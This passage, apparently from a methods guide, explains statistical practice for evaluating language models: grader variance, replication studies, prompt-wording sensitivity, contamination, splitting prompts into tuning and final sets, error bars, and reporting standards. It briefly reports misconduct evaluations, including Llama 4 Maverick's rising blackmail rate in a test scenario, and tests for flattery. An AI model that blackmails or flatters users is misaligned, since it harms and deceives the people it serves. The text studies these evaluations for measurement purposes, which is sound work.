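Three graders give only a rough estimate of how much graders in general differ in leniency, just as three runs gave only a rough standard deviation for Jais 3. Messing reports that 95% intervals based on three levels of a condition contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. In his simulations, a bootstrap that generates new data from the fitted model corrected this.

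Graders are also hard to treat as a random sample, since nobody draws them from a list. Messing's model treats the choice of grader as fixed, so the result applies only to the graders used. An evaluator with three graders should report the score from each as well as the average.

An average across graders can be meaningless. When Messing's three graders compared political answers in pairs, one chose the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, another 22% to 34%, and the third 55% to 71%. He left this test out of his coverage results because no interval can make an average of such incompatible judgments meaningful.

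Adding more AI graders does not remove a bias that they all share, so people need to check some of the grades. In another of Messing's tests, nine people judged 50 answers about state institutions. AI graders matched the human majority on every answer in the third where the AI judgements varied least, but on only 55% in the third where they varied most. Human checkers with limited time should start with the answers on which the AI graders disagree.

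### Another team

A second team can find errors that the first team can't see in its own work, but it needs a protocol it can run. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Only 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to provide complete code and data. On closer inspection, only five of those were suitable to rerun.

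None of the five studies reproduced fully, and only two seemed partly reproducible. The team reran the studies repeatedly and counted an original result as reproduced if it fell within the 95% interval of the new results. This test is demanding for a study with many results. If a sound study reports ten independent numbers, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside its interval. The hosted models may also have changed since the original experiments, and five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate for the field. The finding that usable code and data were lacking is more reliable.

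Researchers usually call reusing a team's code and data "reproduction" and collecting new data to test the same claim "replication", although they use the terms inconsistently. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) attempted to replicate five published findings about prompting. It tested them on six models, using 750 reasoning questions that the researchers had checked by hand.

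| Change to the prompt | Original finding | Replication, average over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy improved by 36% on average | No change |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Better answers | 1% gain, not significant |
| Adding an emotional appeal | Performance improved by up to 115% | 1% gain, not significant |
| Describing the user as uneducated | Worse answers | No significant change |
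| Repeating the question | Accuracy improved by 2.5% to 2.7% | Significant gain for the two Llama 3 models only |

Vaugrante and colleagues replicated only the last finding, and only in part. They had hypothesized that the original effects would not recur, which they believed would prove the claims "either wrong or not generalizable". These are different verdicts, and the evidence differs from finding to finding. The original claim about emotional appeals was exaggerated because the team highlighted the most effective of its 11 appeals, while the average improvement across all 11 in its own data was only 2.6%.

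The advice to think step by step may have become unnecessary for newer models, which often do so without being told. GPT-3.5 often did not and still gained nothing from the advice, so this can't be the whole explanation. The replication also used different questions, and the original study may have been right about its own models and tasks.

Some of the tests were too small to be conclusive. On one set of 150 questions, a small Llama model scored 8.7 points higher with an emotional appeal, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). The test treated the two conditions as unrelated samples even though the model had answered the same questions in both, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

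### When a rerun disagrees

A rerun does not refute the original result just because one was significant and the other was not. Suppose an evaluator tests 500 prompts in the doctor example, with two trials per condition, and finds that mentioning a medical job raises agreement with mistaken claims by 6 points (p = 0.002). A second team repeats the evaluation on the same prompts and finds an increase of 2 points (p = 0.30).

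The right test is whether the 4-point gap between the two results is larger than chance would explain. Both teams used the same prompts, so if nothing else changed, the results differ only because of chance in the trials. The standard error of the gap is then about 2.4 points and p is about 0.10, so the two runs are compatible. Their average is a 4-point effect with a standard error of 1.5 points (p = 0.009). Together, the original and the "failed" rerun are still good evidence of an effect, though probably a smaller one than the first team reported.

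If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the second team should next find out which condition caused it. It can start by regrading the original answers, which requires no new trials and tests only the grader. It can then run the original code on the original model version, and change the provider, the software and the model one at a time. If the difference appears only with a newer model, the original claim may have been true of the older one, but if it appears when the team corrects a bug in the grading code, the claim was probably wrong.

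Sometimes the provider has withdrawn the old model and nobody saved its answers. The second team can then report that the effect is absent from the current model, but it can't determine whether the first team made a mistake.

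## Testing on held-out and reworded prompts

Rerunning an evaluation on the same prompts leaves any peculiarity of those prompts in place. To find out how far a result extends beyond them, the evaluator has to reword the prompts, draw new ones from the same source, or go to a different source. Each of these tests supports a different claim. In the doctor example, they could look like this:

| Test | Example | What a similar result supports |
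|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, reworded | The same 40 mistaken medical claims, phrased differently | The effect does not depend on the exact wording |
| New prompts, same source | 40 other claims from the same list of 2,000 | The effect holds across the list |
| Different source | Mistaken claims that patients posted on a health forum | The effect extends beyond the list, at least to this forum |

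### Why paraphrases of 40 prompts count as 40 clusters

Suppose the evaluator writes ten paraphrases of each of the 40 claims and runs each paraphrase once per condition. If the mention of being a doctor has an unusually strong effect on one claim, it will probably have a strong effect on all ten of its paraphrases. The 400 texts therefore form 40 clusters, and the evaluator should average the results within each cluster before computing a standard error.

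The between-prompt variance of the effect was 0.04. If 0.03 of this comes from the claims themselves and 0.01 from how each one happens to be worded, 400 trials per condition give these standard errors:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 claims, one wording each, ten trials | 4.2 points |
| 40 claims, ten paraphrases each, one trial | 3.9 points |
| 400 claims, one wording each, one trial | 2.9 points |

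Paraphrasing is slightly better than repeating the same text because it averages out chance effects of wording. But an evaluator who treated the 400 paraphrases as independent prompts would report a standard error of about 2.9 points when the real one is 3.9. Even with unlimited paraphrases, the standard error would still be √(0.03/40), or 2.7 points.

A model can also score differently on new prompts from the same source than on prompts from a different source. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents on recent problems in open-source software. The best agent solved 22.96% of the new problems from projects that the older SWE-bench benchmark also uses, and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects had less code. The agent had solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, so most of the drop was already present on new problems from the same projects. Some of that drop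 probably occurred because the new problems were harder, since engineers had removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

### Wording experiments on GPT-4

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, simple tasks with answers that a program could check. In one of them, the model had to count how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches. One wording asked the question and then gave the list, while the other gave the list first. In a third condition, the question came first but the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each percentage below rests on 500 newly generated lists:

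| List length | Question first | List first | Question first, other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

Putting the list first in the prompt raised accuracy by 7.6 to 31.2 points. The usual 95% interval for 500 lists extends at most 4.4 points either way, so chance in the choice of lists can't explain the larger shifts. Testing more lists would not have revealed the effect of wording, because all 500 shared the same wording. Ball and colleagues treat this as a case of the fixed-effect fallacy, which Clark described for nouns and verbs and which here applies to prompt wordings.

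It was hard to guess which changes would affect accuracy, or whether they would raise or lower it. When the team attached a person's name to each of 21 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at sorting them fell from 88% to 15%, but its accuracy at finding the median rose from 36% to 66%. GPT-4 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number correctly in 80% of trials, but in 69% when the two-digit number came first.

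Two wordings are enough to show that wording matters, but not to estimate how much scores vary across wordings. For lists of 20, the 28-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between wordings, but the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 9 points to far more than the scale allows. The tasks were also unusually hard for a language model answering directly. The prompts did not ask GPT-4 to reason step by step, and the team did not let it write a program to do the counting.

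### Instructions, models and chance in creative tasks

A January 2026 study, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the effect of wording with other sources of variation. It asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the instructions and 100 answers per version from each model. An automated scorer rated the ideas for originality, and a program counted them. The variance divided as follows:

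| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the instructions | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular pairings of model and version | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The 36% share for instructions would have been far lower if the team had tested only minor paraphrasing. Five of the ten versions used strategies meant to change the answers, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Versions with synonyms, a different order of information or spelling mistakes scored about the same as the baseline for originality.

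All ten versions also concern one object, so they amount to ten wordings of a single prompt, and the study gives no estimate of how originality varies from task to task. It does show that the choice of instructions can change a ranking. Grok 4.1 ranked first when told that it was exceptionally creative but as low as eleventh with other versions, while Gemini 3 Pro always ranked first or second.

### How sensitive newer models are

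Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier reports came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the variation to rigid scoring methods, such as answer matching that rejects a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way. With such scoring, a template that changes how the model phrases its answers can lower the score without making the answers worse.

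Small rewordings now tend to have little effect on average scores in ordinary question answering. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing about 400 questions on common misconceptions lowered the accuracy of four older GPT models by 0.8 to 2.6 points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompt styles on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed equivalence tests with a 2-point margin for every pair of styles. Scores had little room to vary, though, because the leading models scored between 97% and 99%. One small model had seemed sensitive to prompt style on a 77-question test, but the effect did not recur on the larger set.

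A model's average score can stay stable even when many of its answers to individual prompts change. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added irrelevant statements to logic puzzles. GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of the puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its average barely changed. For anyone who needs the model to answer one question consistently, those changes are more informative than the average.

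Larger rewordings can still matter a lot. In the same experiments, shuffling the statements changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered it by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a bigger effect on a legal classification task where about half the correct answers were "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of questions with a prompt that included worked examples, and to 45.5% with a simpler prompt. An evaluator who used only the first prompt could have concluded that the model was unable to read contracts, when the problem was the prompt's format.

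These tests cover models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be steadier. There is also much less evidence about behaviour than about right and wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the prompt, so rates of misconduct may be less stable than accuracy.

Before the main run, the evaluator can write about five versions of the instructions and try each on the same random subset of prompts, which takes little compute. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should use several versions in the main run and report the score for each. Choosing only the version with the highest score would tend to overstate the model's performance.

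### How a fixed set of prompts can mislead

New prompts are necessary because either the model or the evaluator may have adapted to the old ones.

A model can adapt to a benchmark when its training data include the prompts or their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a benchmark unaided but has memorised the answers to a random 10% of it. Its score will then be 64%, and running the benchmark more times will only make that estimate more precise.

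OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a direct search for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns to elicit details that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact human-written fix from a fragment of the problem description, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix from the task ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have leaked them through its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

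The search proves that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. Some evidence suggests that it helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it.

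An evaluator can also overfit by tuning the evaluation on the test prompts. Keeping the best of ten versions of the instructions inflates the score in the same way as publishing the best of ten models. If there are 100 prompts, every version has a true score of 60% and the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best score is about 5 points too high on average. Similarly, an evaluator who adjusts a grader's instructions until it grades a set of answers correctly can't use those answers to show that the grader is accurate.

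Behavioural tests such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario are open to this error too. To estimate how common a behaviour is, researchers need new scenarios that nobody has adjusted in response to the model's answers.

### Remade test sets

The most direct check is to rebuild the benchmark and compare the scores. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, following its original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If developers had just fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder.

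In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a private counterpart to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8k. The final version of their paper reports that some model families scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models dropped very little. Unequal drops are more worrying than a uniform one because they can change which model appears to be better.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the quantity that such studies estimate as

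inflation gap = score on public prompts − score on matched private prompts

and notes that a lower private score can reflect unfamiliarity, greater difficulty or both. It cites a 2024 study that required its private questions to pass four statistical checks of similarity to the public ones. Some of the 20 models still scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions.

### Public and private scores in 2025 and 2026

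Benchmark designers now often create a public and a private set from the start. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,000 tasks that require agents to use real software tools, and divided them at random into 500 public and 500 private ones. Nineteen of 20 models scored higher on the public half, and the gaps across all 20 ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's.

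For a model that passes 65% of tasks, the standard error of the gap between two random halves is about 3 points, so a gap of 5 points could be due to chance. Every model ran on the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, nearly all the gaps would be positive. An easier half less convincingly explains the differences between providers, but models from one provider may share strengths that suit one half. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason for further checks, not as evidence of contamination.

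Measuring the gap before publishing any problems would remove much of this doubt. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested models on 820 private reasoning problems and then released 615 of them. The models' estimated abilities on those 615 and on the other 205 had a correlation of about 0.97. Since no model could have trained on either part, any gap at that stage reflects chance or difficulty. If future models do relatively better on the released problems than this baseline predicts, contamination becomes a much more likely explanation.

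Comparing scores on public and private questions is imprecise when the public set is small. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. Its 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points. The team calculated this interval by resampling the models, so it doesn't account for chance in the choice of public questions. If the questions' average scores across models have a standard deviation of 30 points, that choice alone gives a standard error of about 6 points. The lower public scores can't rule out contamination, as the paper acknowledges.

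When the private prompts come from a different source, the gap becomes harder still to interpret. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 731 public coding tasks from open-source projects and 276 private ones from start-ups' commercial software:

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |

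The drops are too large to be due to chance, but the commercial software may be harder to work on. Whatever the cause, the commercial scores are probably the better guide for a company with its own software. To measure overfitting, the team kept another 858 tasks from open-source projects like those in the public set, and did not use them in the paper.

### Splitting the prompts before tuning

An evaluator who has a single set of prompts can still get an honest final score by following four steps.

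1. Split the prompts at random before trying anything on the model. Keep families together, so that paraphrases of one prompt or questions about one passage never end up on both sides.
2. Lock the final set, along with the grader and the pass mark. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, lets others verify later that the prompts stayed the same.
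3. Adjust the instructions, settings and grader using only the tuning set, then run the final set once.
4. Report both scores, with the number of prompts behind each.

Using the final set only once is the hardest rule to keep. If the evaluator sees a disappointing score, improves the instructions and runs the final set again, that set has become a second tuning set. Changing the pass mark afterwards causes a similar problem. The AusClinBench plan, dated 10 July 2026, set a pass mark of 90% for deciding whether the leading model had mastered the policies. The team raised it to 95% in September, after seeing results. The paper discloses the change, so readers can apply the original pass mark.

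### The network's 20 to 30% rule

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends using two to five prompts for initial exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the prompts reserved for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

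The proportions leave very little for the final score on a small benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, the science test in NIST's study, has 198 questions. For a model that gets about half of them right, the 95% interval would extend this far either way:

| Share kept for the final score | Questions | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | ±15 points |
| 30% | 59 | ±13 points |
| 50% | 99 | ±10 points |
| 80% | 158 | ±8 points |
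| All, with no tuning | 198 | ±7 points |

With 40 final questions, an evaluator could not reliably tell a model that scores 50% from one that scores 60%. Comparing the final score with the tuning score is even less precise. A drop of up to 17 points between 158 tuning questions and 40 final ones could be due to chance.

The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share. For a small benchmark and a short list of options, it often makes sense to reverse the proportions. Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two versions of the instructions, one of which truly scores 5 points higher, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. The evaluator will pick the better version about 90% of the time with 158 tuning questions and about 74% of the time with 40. Tuning on 40 questions instead of 158 therefore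 lowers the expected score by less than one point, while the final interval shrinks from ±15 to ±8 points.

A larger tuning set is easier to justify when the evaluator has many settings to explore, or when missing a dangerous ability would be worse than an imprecise score. Even then, it may be better to tune on similar questions from another benchmark and keep the scarce prompts for testing.

If a program does all the tuning, the evaluator can also use every question for both tuning and testing. The program tunes on four fifths of the questions and tests on the remaining fifth, then repeats this until each question has been tested once. The average score describes the tuning method rather than one final version of the instructions. This does not work when a person does the tuning, because they can't forget the questions they have already read.

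The network's advice does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, but the same separation is useful there. Evaluators who write their own scenarios can often make it easier by writing more of them. In the doctor example, the list of 2,000 mistaken claims is long enough to supply 100 tuning prompts and 500 final ones. Adding prompts is harder for other benchmarks, such as GIM, where each problem took about 11 hours of work, so 100 more would take about 1,100 hours.

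### Sequestered data and the cost of secrecy

An evaluator can also keep the final prompts permanently secret and run developers' models on them itself. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Organisations supply unpublished data with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. It plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

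At launch, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) had three image-based tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests have 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking human genome data and 3,000 on recognizing public safety events. NIST's AITE page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

Keeping test data secret prevents developers from training on it, but does not make the test representative of other work. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, though some results may generalise once there are many more tasks. Developers can also submit many versions to a secret test and keep the best score, so the test needs a limit on submissions or a regular supply of new prompts.

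The main drawback of held-out prompts is that outsiders can't inspect them, and inspection of public benchmarks has found serious faults. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and at least 59.4% had material faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In that audit, an automated review supervised by researchers flagged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, while a panel of software engineers flagged 249.

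Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, which is more than the share of tasks that were sound, and some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete solutions. The faults could therefore raise some scores and lower others.

OpenAI could find these faults because the tasks were public. SWE-Bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks were built by the same procedure from the same kind of source, so they may well have similar faults, but outside readers cannot check.

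Publishing a random sample of the secret prompts reduces this problem, since readers can use it to estimate how many of the rest are faulty. If they find no faults in a sample of 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty prompts is still about 10%. Independent auditors can also inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator can publish all the prompts once a newer set has replaced them.

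## Writing the claim and checking someone else's

An evaluator could summarise the doctor example as "B showed the behaviour more than A across 25 cycles (p = 0.002, d = 0.69)", where the user mentions being a doctor in condition B but not in A. The numbers are correct, but the data do not establish that mentioning a medical job makes the model agree with mistaken medical claims in general, which is how most readers would understand the sentence.

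### Rewriting the claim step by step

The first change is to name the behaviour and the conditions: "The model agreed with mistaken medical claims more often when the user mentioned being a doctor." Readers can then judge whether the test resembles their own use of the model and ask how the grader recognised agreement.

The numbers of prompts and trials come next. "Across 25 cycles" could mean 25 passes through four prompts or through 4,000. If the claim specifies 40 prompts with 25 trials each per condition, readers can see that a general conclusion rests on 40 prompts, regardless of the number of trials.

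The claim should report the raw rates, 30% and 24%, instead of d, which here depends on the number of prompts. Readers can compare a difference of 6 percentage points with whatever difference matters to them. They also need both rates, because a rise from 1% to 7% would be more striking than one from 24% to 30%.

The interval over prompts, −1 to 13 points, replaces the p-value over cycles. It shows that the average effect on claims of this kind could be zero or twice the estimate.

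That interval means little unless the report says which population of claims it applies to. If the evaluator drew the 40 claims at random from a list of 2,000, the interval applies to that list and not, for example, to claims that patients post on a health forum. If the evaluator picked the 40 by hand, the report should say so, and readers should treat the interval's width as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

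The last addition is whether anyone has rerun the evaluation or tested the effect on held-out prompts. If the report is silent, readers can't tell whether nobody tried or somebody tried and got a different result. The full claim now reads:

> The evaluator drew 40 prompts at random from a list of 2,000 mistaken medical claims and ran each one 25 times per condition. The model agreed with the claim in 30% of trials when the user mentioned being a doctor and in 24% otherwise, a difference of 6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the whole list, computed over prompts, is −1 to 13 points, so the average effect could be zero. For these 40 prompts alone, it is 2 to 10 points. Nobody has rerun the evaluation independently or tested the effect on held-out prompts.

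If an abstract has room for only one sentence, that sentence should still include the number of prompts and the interval: "In a test on 40 prompts, mentioning a medical job raised agreement with mistaken claims by 6 points (95% interval over prompts: −1 to 13)."

If the evaluator later runs 500 held-out prompts with two trials per condition and finds a 5-point difference, the interval will be about 1 to 9 points. The evaluator should then lead the claim with that result and give the 40-prompt result as background.

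### Working out the unit behind a p-value

The original sentence doesn't give the unit of analysis, but a reader can recover it. In a t-test on n differences, the test statistic is

t = d × √n

With 25 cycles, t is 0.69 × 5, or 3.45, which gives the reported p-value of 0.002. If the 0.69 had come from 40 per-prompt differences, t would be about 4.4 and p about 0.0001. The evaluator must therefore have tested over cycles, so the result applies only to these 40 prompts. This check works only when d and p come from the same differences. If no plausible n gives the reported p from the reported d, the reader has to ask the evaluator how each was calculated.

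Readers can also use a score to check the number of trials. If a model answers each of 40 prompts once and a grader marks each answer right or wrong, the score must be a multiple of 2.5%, so it can be 30% or 32.5% but not 31%. A reported 31% means there were several trials per prompt, partial credit, missing answers or a mistake.

### What a report should state

| What to state | Why | What to suspect if it is missing |
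|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts and how the evaluator chose them | Limits how far the result can extend | Very few prompts, or prompts kept because they produced the effect |
| Trials per prompt | Affects the precision of the fixed-set score | One trial each, or uneven numbers after failed trials |
| Target of the claim | Determines which interval is right | A fixed-set interval behind a general claim |
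| Unit of analysis behind every p-value and error bar | Prompts, trials and cycles can give very different answers | Trials or cycles counted as if they were prompts |
| Difference in raw units, with its interval | Shows the size of the effect and the precision | A trivial or very uncertain difference |
| Score on each prompt, with a label for its family | Lets readers redo the tests and pair the models | A few prompts that account for the whole effect |
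| All runs, model variants and instructions attempted | Lets readers allow for selection | The best of several attempts |
| Grader, and how often it agreed with people | Grading errors can shift the score | A grader that nobody checked |
| Model version, settings and dates | Makes a rerun possible | A comparison between scores from different setups |
| Any rerun or held-out test, and its result | Tests the setup and the choice of prompts | No such test, or one that failed |

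Many evaluators leave these items out from habit, so an omission is a reason to ask, not proof of a fault. Per-prompt scores are the most useful item because they let a reader check several of the others. In the doctor example, a reader with a file of 40 rows and two columns could redo the prompt test and find that p is 0.10.

### Error bars without labels

The unit and the confidence level matter for charts too. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) looked at recent charts from AI developers and found that most error bars extended one standard error either way, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader has to roughly double its length to get a 95% interval.

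Whether error bars show 95% intervals or one standard error makes a large difference when a reader compares two models. Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. The p-value for the difference between the scores is about 0.006 if the bars are 95% intervals, but about 0.16 if they show one standard error.

Doubling the error bars doesn't help if they measure the wrong kind of variation. Arawjo objects that a label on recent Anthropic results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", leaves the confidence level unclear. It also suggests that Anthropic resampled the trials and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars describe the score on those particular problems and are too narrow for a claim about similar ones. The only report Arawjo found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

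### A bound for scores without an interval

Many scores come with no error bar at all. If each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1 and the prompts are unrelated, the standard error for the general score is at most

√(s(1 − s)/N)

where s is the score and N the number of prompts. For right-or-wrong scores with one trial per prompt, this is the usual formula. With more trials or with partial credit, it is an upper limit. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of the squared prompt scores can't exceed s. The variance is that average minus s², so it can't exceed s − s², which is s(1 − s). A reader therefore doesn't need to know the number of trials.

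Multiplying by 1.96 gives the widest 95% interval that chance in the prompts and trials would justify:

| Prompts | Score of 50% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±9 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

The right N may not be clear from the benchmark's name. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. The original MATH test has 5,000, so a reader who went by the name would calculate a standard error about a third as large as the right one.

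With few prompts or extreme scores, the Wilson interval is again safer. For 99.4% on 500 problems, it runs from 98.3% to 99.8%.

The bound fails when prompts come in families, such as questions about the same passage. On the reading test DROP, the bound on the standard error is 0.5 points, but Miller's clustered calculation gave 1.3. Using the 588 passages as N, instead of the questions, raises the bound to 2.1 points. This is a reasonable fallback if the families are of similar size.

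For scores on another scale, the reader can replace s(1 − s) with (s − lowest) × (highest − s). An average rating of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, over 100 prompts, has a standard error of at most 0.16. Ratings without a fixed top and bottom, such as those on Chatbot Arena, have no such bound. Like an ordinary confidence interval, the bound does not account for bias.

It is much less useful for differences. Without the scores on each prompt, the only guaranteed limit on the standard error of a difference is the sum of the two separate limits. In the doctor example, that sum is 14 points, while the true standard error is 3.6 points.

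### What official and professional guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft voluntary guideline, AI 800-2. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST's latest draft instead covers studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

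In its draft AI 800-2, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalize results beyond the benchmark's scope (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). According to the Princeton University group's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators consider releasing item-level results and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The group also identifies two sources of variation, the sampling of answers and the sampling of test items. The draft focuses on capabilities, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to other model properties.

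The July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per item, doing a power analysis where possible, and reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It also advises evaluators to keep full logs and record which settings they tried and discarded. It does not cover how to interpret results or test how a model tends to behave.

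The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume developers who follow the code comply with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. The experts who led the drafting expected these duties to affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

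Appendix 3 of that chapter requires internal validity (flaws in the test should not explain the result), external validity (the result should hold outside the test) and reproducibility (others should be able to obtain the result again). Signatories must usually also bring in qualified outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Unlike the network's document, the code covers behavioural tendencies, which it calls propensities.

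*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised in June 2026) sets out eight guidelines for academic work. It separates what researchers must do from what they should do, and includes a checklist for authors and reviewers. The guidelines are voluntary, but a journal's reviewers could insist on them.

| Guidance | Uncertainty | Detailed data | Behavioural tendencies |
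|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Intervals or standard errors | Consider item-level results | Not the focus |
| International Network | Intervals or standard errors, several trials | Keep full logs | Left out |
| European Commission code, Appendix 3 | Internal and external validity, reproducibility | Reports go to the EU's AI Office | Included |
| Baltes and colleagues | Inferential statistics where applicable | Report logs of the model's interactions | Included only where they matter for software engineering |

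An evaluator could follow some of this guidance and still publish the original claim about the doctors. The network asks for a standard error but doesn't say whether to compute it over prompts or cycles, so either the cycle test's 1.7 points or the prompt test's 3.6 would satisfy it. NIST's guidance is more specific because it names both sources of variation, and its separate report AI 800-3 shows which interval to use for each target. The EU's three requirements are broad enough to cover the problem but don't give a procedure. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists practices that may help evaluators meet them.

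The gap is widest for claims about tendencies, like the one about doctors. Someone testing for flattery or blackmail has to borrow most of the statistical advice from guidance on capabilities. That mostly works because the formulas are the same, but the guidance doesn't explain how to choose scenarios that represent a wider population.

### How published results measure up

Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects evaluation results from leaderboards, test software and community contributions, and checks what information accompanies them. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

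| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting needed for a rerun | 96.5% |
| Agent results without a recorded plan or limits for the evaluation | 100% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of the fields |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |

The basic settings are the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus a few more for agents. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers reported none of these settings, while the outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

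These figures probably overstate how much information developers withhold, because a field in the database can be empty even when the developer published the setting in a document that the software did not read. But someone comparing scores on a leaderboard probably hasn't read that document either. The test is lenient in one respect, because a result can pass without giving the number of trials or an interval.

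Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so exceeding it doesn't show that a score is wrong. If the within-prompt variance were 1/6, as in Miller's example, two single-cycle runs on the same 100 prompts would differ by more than 5 points nearly 40% of the time. The missing settings make it hard to tell such noise from a real difference in setup.

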